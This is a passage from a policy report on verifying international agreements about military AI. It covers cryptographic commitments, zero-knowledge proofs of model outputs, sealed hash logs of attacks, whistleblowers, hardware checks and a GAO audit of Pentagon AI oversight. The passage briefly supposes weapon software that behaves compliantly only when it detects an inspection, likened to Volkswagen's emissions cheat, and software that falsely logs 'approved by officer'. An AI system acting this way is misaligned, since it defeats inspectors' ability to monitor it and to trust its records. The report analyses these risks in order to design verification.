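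Without the random number, the rival could guess the contents. A day has 86,400 seconds, so with two possible decisions there are only 172,800 texts to try, which a laptop could do in about a second. A random number of 256 bits makes the list far too long for any computer to try.

A state that makes a cryptographic commitment to a file must eventually reveal the file, but a zero-knowledge proof can establish a claim about it without revealing it. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston explained the idea with marbles in a 2014 article in *Nature*. Suppose a host has two covered cups with 37 marbles in each, and wants to prove that the numbers are equal without revealing them. The host prepares two covered buckets with 63 marbles in each. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in both. This gives the inspector evidence that the cups held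 equal numbers, without revealing that each held 37.

If the cups actually held 37 and 30, the host could prepare buckets with 63 and 70. The totals would be right only if the inspector chose the matching pairs, a one in two chance. Over ten rounds with freshly filled cups and buckets, a cheating host would escape detection about once in 1,024 attempts.

Glaser and his colleagues wanted to use the method to show that an object was a real nuclear warhead without revealing its design. In 2016 a team tested it with neutron beams, using blocks of metal in place of warheads.

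The software versions can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues produced such a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow to use during an attack, though an army could make the proof afterwards. The proof also covers only the calculation, which is a larger limitation for an agreement about human involvement. It can't establish that an officer looked at the screen or that the army used no other model.

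### Sealed logs of attacks

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 paper by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes a direct way to check human control of weapons. An army would record what the operator saw and did in each attack. It would keep the recording but deposit the recording's hash code with a treaty organisation. If another state disputed an attack, the organisation could ask for the recording of that attack and check it against the code.

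For the swarm, the record would contain the list of radars, the time the commander approved it and the instructions loaded into the drones. This could settle the question that video and wreckage left open. For targeting software, the record would show how long the officer spent on each target, so 360 approvals in an hour would be obvious.

Depositing one code per attack would reveal how often the army was fighting. The army could instead combine the codes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one code was left for the whole day. It could deposit a daily code even when there had been no attacks. To prove later that one record was among a day's 1,024, it would need to reveal only ten other codes.

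The hash code can prevent an army from rewriting a record, but the army could still enter false information when it makes one. Software that attacked without an officer's approval could write "approved by officer" into the log. Investigators would need another source, such as an interview with the officer named in the log. An army could also claim that an inconvenient record had burned with a command post, so the agreement would have to say how many missing records count as a breach. Opening even one record might reveal how sharp a drone's camera is. That is a reason to let a few agreed experts view the record under managed access instead of publishing it.

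No state is known to have tried sealed logs for weapon decisions, but the underlying technique is already in common use. For years, web browsers have used public logs built from hash codes to help expose forged security certificates.

### What staff can report

Inspectors can also interview the people who do the work. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which employees would be allowed to see some of what their employer had declared. They would meet inspectors in person at regular intervals, so that a meeting would not mark anyone as an informer. The questions would stay within an agreed scope, so that an engineer could say a declaration was false without describing the model.

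A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4. If each had a 2 per cent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99 per cent. If only eight people knew, it would be 15 per cent. Both chances are probably lower in practice, because a government hiding a violation would choose loyal people and watch them. As AI does more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a violation.

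Telling a foreign inspector about a secret weapon is a serious crime almost everywhere. Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of his country's secret weapons plant in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. A promise to protect informants would mean little unless each state changed its secrecy laws to allow reports to inspectors. Even then, a soldier would have to believe the promise.

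### How long would it take?

The times in the table come from Scher and Thiergart, except for the entries on staff, sensors and logs.

| Method | What exists | Time to a working version |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspections | Long practice in other treaties | Could start at once |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Long practice in other fields | Little preparation |
| Registry of chips and their locations | Partial lists made by researchers | Under 1 year |
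| Chips that allow private tests of a model | A pilot; security against states doubtful | 1 to 4 years |
| Chips that prove their location by signal timing | Some of the needed features | 2 to 4 years |
| FlexHEG devices | Designs and early research | 2 to 5 years |
| Data taps and power sensors | Some parts; the analysis is unsolved | No estimate |
| Sealed logs of attacks | A proposal and the basic cryptography | No estimate |

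Scher and Thiergart have little confidence in most of these estimates. They assume that governments want an agreement as badly as the United States wanted security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their timelines therefore start when a large effort begins, and no government has announced one. Baker and colleagues found between $6 million and $14 million in private grants for research on such hardware in 2024 and 2025.

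Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known sites. They argue that inspectors with permanent access could already prevent violations there, because they could cut off the power if every other check failed. But they consider only whether this is technically possible, and leave out law and sovereignty.

### Why military sites are harder

No army would let a foreign inspector switch off the computers that run its air defences, so shutdown, the last resort that makes a commercial data centre controllable, isn't available. Less drastic methods are also hard to use, because armed forces keep classified networks apart from the internet and control every device that goes near them. A foreign sensor that measured a command centre's electricity use might reveal that the staff had started working through the night, which could help an adversary before an attack.

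Scale is another problem. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months, and they acknowledge that small models may be enough for narrow military purposes.

The software is also harder to shield than a warhead. An inspector can count warheads under covers without learning their design. In targeting software, the code that decides whether to wait for an officer may sit beside the code that identifies the target, and an enemy who saw the identification code could design decoys. This makes the trade-off between transparency and security especially awkward, and it helps explain Harack and colleagues' doubts about detailed rules for weapons.

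Inspectors might do better to check behaviour, which they could do without seeing any code. They could choose one air-defence battery out of ten, watch its crew fight off simulated missiles, and see whether it ever fired without approval. The host could cover the screens that show radar data and use invented targets. Inspectors would learn only how that battery behaved that day, not how it would behave in a war.

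### The Pentagon's own records

A state can't show others records it never kept. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Government Accountability Office on 14 October 2026, gives a rare view of what one military could show. The auditors asked whether the Pentagon's AI projects follow its own "responsible AI" guidelines, which rest on six principles from a 2021 memo, including testing and real-time monitoring. The guidelines aren't binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the memo was "not a department instruction", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

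The auditors surveyed officials at ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, each about one project. The projects included tools to identify targets automatically. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) details their answers. Four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the principles. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, and three didn't know. Every official reported at least one step towards proper oversight.

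The offices meant to supervise this work were not functioning well. The division responsible for the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. A council set up to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The department accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to define the council's duties and deal with the staff shortage, but NPR reported that it had carried out neither by 22 October.

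These findings don't show that the United States broke an agreement. Ten projects can't represent the whole department, some were at an early stage, and the auditors relied on what officials told them. The survey predates Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, so it can't measure the effect of his order to move faster. It also doesn't show that China keeps better records, because China publishes no comparable audit.

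The findings do show how far the Pentagon is from being able to prove compliance. Any cooperative method begins with a complete declaration, but Pentagon officials told the auditors that they knew of 378 AI projects and that the true number was probably higher. A sealed log would require someone to record how each system was used, but three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would watch the system's output. A foreign inspector would also need a definition of responsible AI that stayed the same between visits, and the definition has already changed. GAO notes that under the January strategy, responsible AI means using models free of company policies that might limit lawful military use.

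### Can inspection work if software changes overnight?

Sceptics doubt that any inspection of software can show lasting compliance. An army could load a compliant program before inspectors arrived and replace it that evening. It might not even need to switch programs, because a weapon's software could comply only when it detected the conditions of an inspection. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars had similar software, which could recognise an emissions test and make the engine run more cleanly until the test was over.

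Random repeat visits would make the first trick riskier. Inspectors could also record a hash of the approved program, then check whether a weapon chosen at random was still running it. They would not have to read the program, but they would have to trust the device that reported the hash. The second trick is harder to stop. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars on ordinary roads, but the equivalent test for a weapon would be to measure it in battle.

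The other main objection is that inspectors may be spies. Newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used equipment installed for United Nations inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi forces. Baker and colleagues answer that both sides could use identical, simple devices with published designs, take some apart at random, and limit how much data each one can send. Hosts could also escort inspectors at all times, as nuclear treaties have long allowed. These precautions would make spying harder, but an army with much to hide might still reasonably refuse inspections.

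Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and thinks it is enough to make cheating so easy to detect and so damaging to the cheater that keeping the agreement becomes the rational choice. That standard is sensible for training in data centres, where counting chips and questioning staff would already create a real risk of discovery. None of the methods tested so far creates much risk of discovery for a state that breaks a rule requiring an officer to approve a drone's target.

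States can still benefit when they cooperate without verification. Lonergan uses a Cold War example to suggest what the American and Chinese incident channel might achieve. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that came close to one another. There were no inspectors, but officers from both navies met every year to review recent complaints, and dangerous encounters became less common. Officers on both sides shared an interest in avoiding collisions, much as the American and Chinese governments now share an interest in knowing whether a drone attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction.

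A channel doesn't help if one side won't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular meetings, like those between the two navies, depend less on decisions made during a crisis. Reciprocal visits, which the two governments have discussed for nuclear sites, could serve a similar purpose for military AI. If American and Chinese officers watched each other's crews approve simulated targets, this wouldn't prove what either side does in war, but it would require them to agree on what counts as an approval, which Bessent's three descriptions of the Shenzhen understanding left open.
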